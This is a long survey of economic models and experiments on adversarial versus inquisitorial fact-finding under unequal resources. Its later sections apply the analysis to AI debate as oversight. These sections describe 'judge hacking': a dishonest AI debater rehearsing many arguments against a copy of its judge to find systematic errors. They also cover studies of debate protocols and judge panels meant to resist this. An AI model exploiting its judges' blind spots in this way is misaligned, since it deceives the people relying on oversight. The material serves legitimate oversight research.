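Let *N* be the number of flips the jury counts, including imaginary ones that represent its prejudices, and let *s* be the share of heads. One more head raises *s* by about (1 − *s*)/*N*, and one more tail lowers it by about *s*/*N*. If a flip costs *c* and lands heads with probability *p*, the plaintiff pays *c*/*p* on average to find a head, and the defendant pays *c*/(1 − *p*) to find a tail. When the stakes are equal and each side searches until the next result is no longer worth its cost, *s*/(1 − *s*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), so *s* = *p* and the jury's estimate is correct. A prejudice in the plaintiff's favour only replaces heads that the plaintiff would otherwise have paid to find.

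If a flip costs the plaintiff *c*<sub>P</sub> and the defendant *c*<sub>D</sub>, the same reasoning gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*c*<sub>D</sub>/*c*<sub>P</sub>)

This is the contest formula with a decisiveness of 1 and a truth advantage of *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 75% and the plaintiff's flips cost three times as much as the defendant's, the jury's estimate falls to 50%. Competition here corrects for the jury's prejudice but not for unequal costs.

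It does not correct every prejudice either. Botelho reports a reply by Farmer and Pecorino in which the bias multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it. For example, if a jury counts every head as two, its odds are doubled no matter how many coin flips the parties pay for. Farmer and Pecorino found that under some conditions the adversarial presentation of evidence makes the initial bias worse.

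### Showing the best of many draws

An advocate who consults several experts usually calls the most helpful one. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a judge who relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party with a neutral investigator who averages a sample of the evidence. The parties have better information but the investigator has no bias, so neither procedure is always more accurate.

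Suppose the true value of a claim is *m*, and honest expert estimates are spread evenly between *m* − 1 and *m* + 1. The plaintiff obtains *n*<sub>1</sub> estimates and reports the highest. The defendant obtains *n*<sub>2</sub> and reports the lowest. On average, the highest is *m* + 1 − 2/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1) and the lowest is *m* − 1 + 2/(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1). If the judge takes the midpoint, the average error, or bias, is

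1/(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1) − 1/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)

The table also shows the noise, which is the standard deviation of the midpoint, and the total error, which combines bias and noise as a root mean square. The last column gives the error of an investigator who averages the same total number of estimates.

| Plaintiff's and defendant's draws | Bias | Noise | Total error | Error of a neutral average |
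|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The plaintiff has nine times as many draws in both unequal rows, but the bias is five times larger in the first than in the second. Suppose the plaintiff claims that *m* is above zero when its true value is −0.3. The judge still rules for the plaintiff 60% of the time when the draws are 9 against 1, but only 2% of the time when they are 90 against 10.

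The poorer side's absolute budget matters so much because no estimate can be further than 1 from the truth. Once the defendant has found an estimate near the bottom of the range, the plaintiff cannot gain much by searching longer. The bias is always below 1/(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1), so a defendant with ten draws limits it to about 0.09 against any opponent. If the plaintiff has nine draws and the defendant has one, giving the defendant three more reduces the bias from 0.40 to 0.10, while taking five away from the plaintiff reduces it only to 0.30. Legal aid therefore helps more than a spending cap here, as it did in Pesendorfer's model.

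The advocates do better than the neutral average when each has many draws, partly because averaging uses this kind of evidence poorly. An investigator who knew that estimates were evenly spread could also take the midpoint of the extremes, and would do at least as well as the parties with the same number of draws. The adversarial procedure therefore does better only if the parties search more, or more cheaply, than an official would. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. It also finds that private wealth limits how much the parties investigate, which can produce large inequalities, whereas the state can control all investigative spending under the inquisitorial rule.

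### Searching until the evidence is good enough

In *On the Economics of Trials* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1998), each side decides after every draw of evidence whether to draw again. It stops once its best evidence is good enough that another draw isn't worth the cost. The court then averages the two sides' estimates of damages.

Suppose the true damage is $100,000 and expert estimates are spread evenly between $50,000 and $150,000. Each estimate costs the plaintiff $4,000 and the defendant $1,000. By the paper's formulas, the plaintiff stops at the first estimate above $110,000, after an average of 2.5 experts, and the defendant stops at the first one below $70,000, after an average of five. The plaintiff spends an average of $10,000 on experts, twice as much as the defendant, but the average award is $95,000, which is less than the true damage. Measuring inequality by money spent would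 therefore wrongly suggest that the plaintiff had the advantage.

Two sides with equal search costs may still search unequally. In a trial that decides liability first and damages later, the defendant stands to lose the award plus the cost of the second stage, while the plaintiff stands to win the award minus that cost. Daughety and Reinganum show that the defendant therefore searches harder in the first stage, which biases the finding on liability in the defendant's favour.

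### Evidence without an upper limit

In the table, the bias falls quickly as the poorer side searches more because the evidence has fixed limits. If the errors are instead normally distributed, very extreme estimates are rare but always possible, and the bias falls more slowly. It is 0.74 standard deviations of a single estimate with 9 draws against 1, and still 0.47 with 90 against 10.

If the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, in both directions, raising both budgets by the same factor eventually stops reducing the bias. Each side's best evidence improves with the logarithm of its number of draws, which Katz's version of the contest formula also assumes about arguments. Once both budgets are large, the bias therefore depends only on their ratio. At nine to one, it settles at about 1.1 times the average size of the error in a single estimate. If extreme errors are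 more common than that, raising both budgets by the same factor makes the bias worse.

Damage estimates cannot fall below zero, but they may have no upper limit, since creative accounting can make them very high. Daughety and Reinganum model such estimates with an exponential distribution whose average is the true damage. When the numbers of draws are fixed at nine for the plaintiff and one for the defendant, the average award is 91% too high. With the numbers reversed, it is 44% too low. Equal numbers of draws also make the average award too high, by 24% with five draws each and by 126% with fifty each.

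Daughety and Reinganum find that when the parties choose how long to search, expensive search favours the defendant and cheap search favours the plaintiff. When search is expensive, the plaintiff draws only a few estimates and is unlikely to find a very high one. If search costs rise with the size of the harm but at a decreasing rate, people with small injuries receive too little and people with large injuries may receive too much.

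### What a judge who knows the budgets can infer

In the evenly spread example, a judge who knows that the plaintiff had nine draws and the defendant one can subtract the bias of 0.40. This reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.30. The remaining error is noise, which is larger than it would be with five draws each.

The judge can reduce the noise by giving the two reports different weights. The highest of nine estimates is usually close to *m* + 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.58 for the defendant's single estimate. A judge who subtracts 0.8 from the plaintiff's figure and gives the result ten times as much weight as the defendant's estimate has an error of 0.17, slightly less than the error when each side has five draws. So if the judge knows exactly how each side searched, the richer side's evidence can be more useful than the poorer side's once the judge has corrected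 it.

This does not hold for every kind of evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether an evaluator learns more from one random observation or from the highest of *k*, when the evaluator knows *k*. Selection pushes the observation upwards, which the evaluator can correct for, but it also changes how much the observation varies. With normal errors, the highest of several observations varies less than a random one, so a larger search always helps the evaluator. With exponential errors, the highest varies more, so a larger search always hurts. As *k* grows without limit, the highest observation reveals the truth completely if the errors are normal or have an upper limit, but not if they are exponential.

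How the advocate searches also matters. If the errors are normal, an advocate who takes a fixed number of draws and shows the best one helps an informed evaluator. Di Tillio and colleagues find that an advocate who shows an observation only because it has passed a fixed threshold leaves the evaluator worse off than a random observation would, even with normal errors.

All these corrections require the judge to know how much each side searched. Suppose the plaintiff reports 0.8 and the defendant reports 0. If the plaintiff had nine draws and the defendant one, subtracting the bias from the midpoint gives an estimate of 0. If the defendant had nine and the plaintiff one, the estimate is 0.8. A judge who cannot tell which side searched harder might settle on the midpoint, 0.4, which would be off by 0.4 in the richer side's favour in both cases. These errors could cancel out over many cases,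 but each one would still disadvantage the poorer party.

Courts are poorly placed to make the correction. Daughety and Reinganum point out that a court cannot observe how many draws a party took, what the draws cost or when the party decided to stop. Legal rules also restrict what a court may infer. A witness's interest in the outcome is not by itself a reason to discount their testimony, and the court may not infer anything from some kinds of silence, such as a refusal to incriminate oneself.

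People also correct badly for selection when they are free to do so. In an experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2015), *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, anyone who understood the selection problem could easily account for it, but essentially no participant did so optimally. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports another experiment, in which participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as theory predicts. The evaluators did not behave as the theory predicts, and the researchers always benefited from the ability to manipulate. The judge who subtracts exactly 0.40 is therefore better understood as an upper limit on what a real judge could achieve.

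### Learning from silence

A judge can also learn from an advocate's failure to produce evidence. Suppose A and B are each right half the time. A finds conclusive proof in 80% of the cases in which A is right, but B finds it in only 20% of the cases in which B is right. If the judge tosses a coin whenever neither has proof, accuracy is 75% and A wins 65% of all cases. But neither having proof is four times as likely when B is right, so a judge who knows this and rules for B in those cases raises accuracy to 90%.

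Suppose the advocates are replaced by an arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof half the time, the average of A's and B's chances. Accuracy is then 75%, because the arbitrator can't infer anything from a party's silence. This example simplifies an argument in Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), which finds adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Under adversarial procedure, the judge gains by choosing which side must prove its case, and so learns something even from contests that seem inconclusive.

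In the example, the whole advantage comes from inequality. Two advocates who each find proof half the time would also give an accuracy of 75%. Raising A's chances to 80% makes A's silence stronger evidence for B, and reducing B's to 20% does not lower accuracy, because the judge rules for B anyway when A has no proof. Shin similarly attributes the superiority of adversarial procedure to increasing returns, since each improvement in a party's information helps the arbitrator more than the last. But the judge must know which party is better informed. A judge who wrongly believed that B was better informed, and so ruled for A whenever both were silent, would be right only 60% of the time.

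In *Do More Powerful Interest Groups Have a Disproportionate Influence on Policy?*, Sharif and Swank (2019) reach a similar conclusion for disputes over something divisible, such as a sum of money. In their model, the decision maker knows how hard it is for each party to search for evidence. The party with easier access to information presents evidence more often if enough is at stake, but the decision maker favors the other party when neither presents any, and on average the easier access gives no advantage.

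In the numerical example, a judge who could divide the sum would give A 20% of it when neither side presents proof, because A then has a 20% chance of being right. A's share across all cases averages exactly half, so the division is neutral on average. But if A is right and finds no proof, it gets only a fifth of what it deserves, because the judge cannot tell an unlucky search from concealment.

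### Expert witnesses and hidden searches

Advocates who can hide what they find may still help a judge, because they search harder than the judge would. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, finds that the adversarial judge benefits from this extra effort and from what can be inferred when an advocate presents no evidence, but loses some of the information that the advocates hide. If that loss is large enough, inquisitorial procedure is more accurate, even though it gives a weaker incentive to search.

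*Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) applies the comparison to expert witnesses. In one system, each litigant can secretly pay to consult one expert, who may find evidence favoring one side. Litigants can hide this evidence but cannot falsify it. In the other system, the judge appoints and pays the experts.

Suppose each side is right half the time, an expert finds evidence in 80% of cases, and that evidence points to the truth 80% of the time. The expert's evidence will favour the plaintiff in 64% of true claims and 16% of false ones. If only the plaintiff consults an expert, and has the expert testify only when the evidence is favourable, a judge who rules for the plaintiff only when the expert testifies will be right 74% of the time. A judge who appointed the expert would do equally well, but one who tossed a coin whenever the plaintiff offered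 no testimony would be right in only 62% of all cases.

Hiring neutral experts has an advantage once there are two of them. Two court-appointed experts who report everything give an accuracy of 79%. One expert for each litigant gives 74%, no better than a single expert, because each litigant hides unfavourable findings.

However, the court may not want to pay for an expert. In the example, a first expert raises the judge's chance of being right from 50% to 74%, but raises the plaintiff's chance of winning from zero to 40%. If both value success equally, the plaintiff will pay up to 40% of that value and the judge only 24%. If the expert's fee falls between those amounts, the plaintiff will hire one but the court will not. Kim identifies this trade-off, which means that replacing party experts with neutral ones could leave some courts with no expert.

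Kim limits each litigant to one expert, but a rich litigant may consult far more. He quotes Samuel Gross's description of a party that informally consults a dozen experts, retains five and presents the most favourable. If a plaintiff could consult twelve experts of the kind in the example, at least one would support the claim in 88% of false cases and almost all true ones. A judge who did not know about the other eleven, and ruled for the plaintiff whenever an expert testified, would be right 56% of the time. Consulting more experts is harmful here because each expert's finding is either for or against the claim, and when a plaintiff can find a favourable expert for almost any claim, having one does little to distinguish true claims from false ones.

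### Forced disclosure

One remedy is to make each side reveal everything it finds, and American civil procedure partly requires this. Discovery, the stage before trial when parties can demand information from each other, gives a poorer litigant access to facts that the opponent already holds. But federal Rule 26 limits access to privileged information and material prepared for trial, as Che and Severinov (2017) note. It also generally protects the opinions of experts whom a party consulted but does not plan to call, so the other eleven experts can stay hidden.

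One reason to protect the results of a search is that forcing parties to reveal what they find destroys their incentive to look, as Sharif and Swank show. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be right and that a judge without evidence would divide the sum equally. If A investigates and must report the result, A gets the whole sum half the time and nothing otherwise. On average A gets half the sum, the same as without an investigation, so A has no reason to pay for one.

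In this setting, a judge who saw exactly how much A had searched would correct for it fully, and A would again gain nothing on average. Knowing how easily each side can search is safer for the judge than observing how much it did, because the judge would then hold a party's silence against it if it had searched less than expected. Sharif and Swank see this as a possible argument for laws that require lobbyists to disclose information about themselves, although they cite a contest model by Denter and colleagues in which making lobbying costs public leads to overspending.

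Some incentive to search remains even when the winner takes everything. A party that would lose without new evidence is no worse off if the result is unfavourable, so it may still search under full disclosure. Its opponent, who would win anyway, has no reason to. Forced disclosure also causes less trouble for documents that a company already has than for investigations it has yet to pay for. With existing documents, it can bring the parties closer to the shared knowledge that Milgrom and Roberts assume, provided the poorer side can afford to read what it receives.

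Courts could instead tax each draw by the richer side or subsidise the poorer side, but Daughety and Reinganum object that a party can misreport how many draws it took. They suggest that courts might obtain some evidence independently, as they often do in child custody disputes and did when a scientific panel assessed the medical evidence on breast implants. American judges can already appoint experts under Rule 706, but according to Kim they seldom do, partly because they worry about interfering with the adversarial process.

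Even if the parties shared all the evidence, they would still be free to interpret it. *Adversarial Decision Making* models two sides that offer competing explanations of the evidence. A more extreme explanation is less likely to win but benefits its side more if it does. The resulting decisions are biased towards the side whose explanation is less likely and more extreme. The bias disappears as the court becomes better at telling which explanation fits the evidence.

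## The judge's error costs, burdens of proof and own mistakes

Even a judge who corrects perfectly for selective evidence will often be unsure who is right, but must still give a verdict. The best verdict then depends on both the evidence and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. It also depends on how well the judge reasons, and a well-resourced advocate may know the judge's weaknesses.

### How sure the judge needs to be

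Suppose the judge puts the probability that A is right at *q*. Wrongly favouring A does harm *C*<sub>A</sub>, and wrongly favouring B does harm *C*<sub>B</sub>. A verdict for A has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)·*C*<sub>A</sub>, and a verdict for B has an expected cost of *q*·*C*<sub>B</sub>. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the judge should find for A only if

*q* > *C*<sub>A</sub>/(*C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub>)

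If convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 50% probability of guilt. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

Now take a rich side and a poor side that are each right half the time. The rich side looks better to the judge in 90% of the cases in which it is right and 50% of those in which it is wrong. The contest formula gives these figures when the truth advantage is 3, decisiveness is 1 and one side spends three times as much as the other. In 100 cases, the judge would see:

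| | Rich side looks better | Poor side looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Rich side is right (50 cases) | 45 | 5 |
| Poor side is right (50 cases) | 25 | 25 |

A judge who sides with whoever looks better is right in 70 of the 100 cases. The rich side looks better in 70 cases and is right in 45 of them (64%), while the poor side looks better in 30 and is right in 25 of them (83%).

If wrongly favouring the rich side does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the judge should find for the rich side only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. It never reaches that threshold, even when it wins the debate, so the judge should always find against it and might as well not hold the debate. Counting the lesser harm as 1, this policy has an expected harm of 0.50 per case. Following the debate would raise that to 0.80, because the judge would wrongly favour the rich side in 25 of the 100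 cases, with a harm of 3 each, and wrongly find against it in another five, with a harm of 1 each.

More generally, a win by the rich side multiplies the odds that it is right by 90/50, or 1.8. Once wrongly favouring the rich side is more than 1.8 times as bad as wrongly favouring the poor one, no win can justify a verdict for it. This limit falls as the gap in spending grows:

| Richer side's spending, as a multiple of the poorer side's | Chance that the richer side is right if it wins | Chance that the poorer side is right if it wins | Highest cost ratio at which the debate still matters |
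|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 56% | 88% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 51% | 90% | 1.03 |

When one side spends a hundred times as much as its opponent and wins, the judge learns almost nothing about who is right. A win for the opponent is strong evidence that the opponent is right, though in this example it never raises the odds above 9 to 1, the square of the truth advantage.

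An advocate can therefore lose because it is rich. In the example with a 75% threshold, the rich side loses all 50 cases in which it is right. It might do better to accept a limit on its spending, since a win between equally funded sides would just reach the threshold.

The judge also needs to know about the imbalance. If wrongly favouring the rich side is twice as bad as the opposite mistake, the judge should find for the rich side only if it has more than a 67% chance of being right. A judge who thinks the sides spent equally will put that chance at 75% when the rich side wins the debate, and will find for it. The expected cost is then 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.50 from ignoring the debate.

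### Who should lose when proof is missing

A burden of proof determines which side loses when neither has produced enough evidence. Under the threshold rule, one reason to place the burden on a party is that wrongly favouring that party would do more harm than wrongly favouring the other. Another reason concerns what each party is likely to know.

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The parties can prove facts but cannot prove how much they know, so the arbitrator can't assume that a silent party is hiding something. In some equilibria, the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule that depends only on the probabilities of the different amounts that might be owed. Shin concludes that the better-informed party should bear the burden of proof, because its failure to produce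 proof is more revealing.

In the earlier example of a well-informed A and a poorly informed B, A has a 20% chance of being right when neither produces proof. The judge should find for B in that case unless wrongly favouring B is more than four times as bad as wrongly favouring A.

The two reasons can conflict, because a criminal defendant often knows more about the facts than the prosecutor does. Starting from even odds of guilt, if innocent defendants could prove their innocence 80% of the time and prosecutors could prove guilt only 20% of the time, a defendant would be 80% likely to be guilty when neither side proved its case. With a 90% threshold for conviction, the court should still acquit, so the burden stays on the prosecution even though the defendant is better informed.

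In the 2006 draft of *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer find that the best burden of proof favours the advocate whose information costs more. In their model, only the advocate who is behind pays for evidence. Putting the burden on the advocate with lower costs therefore makes that advocate pay more often, so the judge gets more evidence from the side that can produce it cheaply.

Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, find that a lawyer's advice has no effect on the outcome if lawyers always disclose all favourable evidence. Advice can help the client if the lawyer can credibly recommend holding back some favourable evidence, or if the advice is expensive. Presumably this is because the judge then can't be sure that a silent party has no favourable evidence.

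### The cost of testimony and exaggeration

Richard Posner proposed judging a legal procedure by the sum of the harm from wrong verdicts and the expense of the procedure. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the debate between the rich and poor sides reduces the expected harm from 0.50 to 0.30 of the harm from one wrong verdict. The debate is therefore worth holding only if it costs less than a fifth of that harm.

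If the rich side spends three times as much because it values winning three times as much, the contest formula implies that the two sides together spend an average of 68% of what the case is worth to the poor side. That spending is justified only if a wrong verdict would do harm equal to at least 3.4 times the poor side's stake. It could do that much harm by, for example, making other companies less careful.

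*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) uses the same sum to compare two ways of deciding who testifies. A judge must set damages. Both parties know the true amount, and either can pay a fixed cost to prove it. In the adversarial version, each party decides whether to testify, while in the inquisitorial version, the judge decides in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both. The harm from a wrong award grows with the square of the error.

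Suppose damages follow a normal distribution with an average of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and testifying costs $10,000. Under the adversarial procedure, the plaintiff testifies if the true amount is above $110,000, and the defendant testifies if it is below $90,000. In between, both stay silent and the judge awards $100,000, so the parties save the cost of testimony when the judge would learn little from it. An inquisitorial judge must either hear a party in every case or award $100,000 in every case.

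By the paper's formulas, the adversarial procedure has the lower total cost if society would pay between about $1,600 and $31,000 to avoid an error of $10,000. Below that range it is better to hear nobody, and above it, to hear a party every time. Inquisitorial procedure therefore does better when the judge cares very little or very much about errors in general, compared with the cost of testimony. This result is not about the balance between two kinds of error.

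Emons and Fluet assume that both parties have the same costs, but even a small difference can shift the burden of proof. If testifying costs the plaintiff $9,000 and the defendant $11,000, the same reasoning gives an award of about $89,000 when neither testifies. The defendant has more reason to stay silent, so silence on both sides suggests that the damages are low. The lower award gives more plaintiffs a reason to testify, which makes the silence of the others even stronger evidence of low damages. As in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the burden falls on the side with the lower costs.

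Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. A slight exaggeration costs almost nothing and increases the award, so nearly everyone who testifies exaggerates. The judge expects this and subtracts the right amount, so the award is still correct, but the money spent on exaggerating is wasted.

The correction works only if the judge knows how costly it is to exaggerate. In a large claim, a party keeps exaggerating until one more dollar of exaggeration costs it a dollar. A party that could exaggerate at a quarter of the usual cost would exaggerate four times as much. A judge who assumed the usual cost would correct for only a quarter of that exaggeration, and the rest would distort the award.

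Parties exaggerate less when both are heard, because the judge averages their claims and each party's exaggeration has less effect on the award. An earlier paper by Emons and Fluet, *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, finds that the judge should hear both parties when the fixed cost of testifying is low, one when it is moderate and neither when it is high.

The main result of Emons and Fluet (2009), stated without qualification, is that inquisitorial procedure does better than adversarial procedure when the judge cares very little or very much about errors. In the 2011 version, they prove this for parties who can only tell the truth, but say that when parties can exaggerate, it holds only if they do not waste too much money doing so. If the parties do waste too much, and the fixed cost of testifying is low, inquisitorial procedure does better however much the judge cares about errors,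 because the judge can require both parties to testify.

### Mistakes that an advocate can look for

These models assume that the judge draws the right conclusions from the debate. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest AI judge gave the wrong verdict, and traced 11 of them to the judge's errors in logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, so more resources for the true side might not have helped. In debates about short stories, by contrast, Khan and colleagues attributed most wrong verdicts to the correct debater, who often failed to quote the passage that would have settled the question.

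A judge's random mistakes make verdicts less accurate, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous in an unequal contest because an advocate can search for them and plan to use them. Suppose a judge would wrongly accept 1% of the arguments that the false side might use, and the false side can rehearse before a copy of the judge. Rehearsing ten arguments would give it about a 10% chance of finding one that works, and rehearsing 300 would give it about a 95% chance. Lawyers can rehearse before a mock jury, but an AI debater may have access to the same model that will judge it. The true side can search for mistakes too, but it needs them less.

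AI researchers call exploiting such mistakes "judge hacking". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, cites Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. They argue on theoretical grounds that juries of diverse judges could reduce the risk. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes judge hacking as the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters.

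*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a debate protocol that could tolerate some systematic errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. When the argument depends on a person's answer to a question, Bob may replace that answer with his own, but only for a small share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors affecting up to that share of questions.

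It is hard to say which questions the share of wrong answers should be measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions but most of the questions in a particular debate, if the debaters steer towards unusual ones. A reader of the post also raised the problem that the answers relevant to any one statement may be such a tiny share of the answers to all possible questions that Bob could replace them all, and Alice could then lose even when she was right. UK AISI also acknowledges that the guarantee becomes less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, because the protocol can then allow only for sets of errors that the debaters can describe efficiently.

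### What the judge already believes

Some systematic errors come from beliefs the judge held before the debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can undermine human supervision of AI systems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and a limited ability to verify what requires expertise.

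Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can overcome false beliefs. They analysed the verdicts of 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological topics. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, and then between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely funded research into them. In the main condition, 92 people read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over the specific claims, and then chose again. AI judges read the same kind of debate.

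| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People whose general belief was true | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People whose general belief was false | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The overall improvement among people was statistically significant. Those who began with a false general belief seemed to improve the most, but they still chose the wrong claim more often than the right one. The false side has an advantage with such judges even if both sides use equal resources.

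Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead, so they heard only one side. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

Confidence was more informative after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that, among all the people who had read a debate about the claim they were judging, 61% of verdicts were correct. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75, 74% were correct. With a cut-off of 85, 75% were correct, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. A judge who needs to be 75% sure might therefore act only on the most confident verdicts and leave the other cases undecided.

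The AI judges knew more than the human judges, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. When Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to start from a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge must abandon a belief. They acknowledge that instructing a model to hold a belief may not have the same effect as a real belief.

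Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on simpler methods only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges can correct individual mistakes, but it can also make the verdict less accurate if each judge is wrong more often than right. For three judges who err independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

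Carro and colleagues found something similar when they formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was correct in 62.5% of the groups, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. But in groups where most members had started with a false general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time.

Panels also make judge hacking harder if their members make different mistakes. If each of three judges is independently wrong about 1% of the false side's arguments, only about 0.03% of those arguments fool a majority. The chance that the false side finds one in 300 rehearsals falls from 95% with a single judge to 9% with the panel. If the judges are three copies of one model with the same blind spots, the chance stays at 95%.

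Current models may be too similar for much of this benefit. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models as judges of whether answers are correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority, and being right did not make minority judges less likely to change. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus significantly reduced its accuracy. Discussion helped when the seven judges drew on different models, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the choice of models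 may not explain the whole improvement. Because the debaters argued fixed claims, the experiments do not show how well a diverse panel would resist a debater who looked for its weaknesses.

### Judges who can check a few facts

Letting the judge verify some of the debaters' claims might seem sure to help, but in one small experiment with AI models it did the opposite. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds, using descriptions that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The false side won this often:

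| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. With only a few checks, it most often went wrong when it checked a broadly true statement from the true side and the other model marked it as false, sometimes over a minor detail. These errors were partly due to faulty checking. The smaller judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement from the false side and then trusting that side more. Both debaters had equal resources here, but a false side with more resources could presumably make more such statements than its opponent could answer.

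## Laboratory experiments with human advocates

Experimenters can decide in advance which side is right and then count how often the verdict is correct. They can also set the price each advocate pays for evidence. Few of the well-known experiments do both, so the evidence on unequal human advocates has to be drawn from several studies.

### Advocates with weaker facts search harder

In the early 1970s, researchers at the University of North Carolina tested the claim that partisan advocates give a judge better information. In their first experiment, published in 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind had either one person or two opposing people present the facts of a case. Decision makers who heard two presenters relied less on their initial bias.

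*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) studied how advocates search for evidence. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in the case of a man who stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The only issue was whether the force was justified. The students bought facts in five rounds, and each additional fact cost more than the last. Half of them represented a client and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

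Prices were the same for everyone, so the students differed only in their facts and their motives. Partisans who expected a partisan opponent bought an average of 27.5 facts when 25% were favourable, but only 17.0 when 75% were. Lind and colleagues then matched students into pairs and compared the facts each pair had found with those it chose to present:

| Pair of advocates | Split of the facts found | Split of the facts presented |
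|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two partisan | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two partisan | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

In the mixed pairs, the first number is the share that favours the partisan's client.

The extra searching explains the 36–64 split. Partisans presented almost nothing that hurt their client, so the one with the weaker facts would have had about 7 favourable facts to show (25% of 27.5) and the opponent about 13 (75% of 17.0), a split of 35 to 65. If both had bought the same number of facts, the split would have stayed at 25 to 75. Froeb and Kobayashi's coin-flip model implies that both sides search equally when their stakes and costs are equal, but the students with the weaker case searched more, which helped that case.

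Whether this helps a judge depends on why the facts were lopsided. The extra search would correct for an unrepresentative sample, but if the facts really favoured one side by three to one, the judge would see a ratio of only 1.8 to one. Lind and colleagues recognised both possibilities, but their experiment could not distinguish between them because it had no judge, verdict or correct answer.

The mixed pairs come closer to a contest between unequal advocates because only one side was trying to win. The partisan shifted the evidence by roughly ten percentage points whether the client's case was weak or strong, so a neutral opponent was not an adequate substitute for a motivated one.

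### A hidden fact and a clue

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) ran an experiment in which one party deserved to lose and knew a fact that discredited its case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled all the evidence and a passive referee decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

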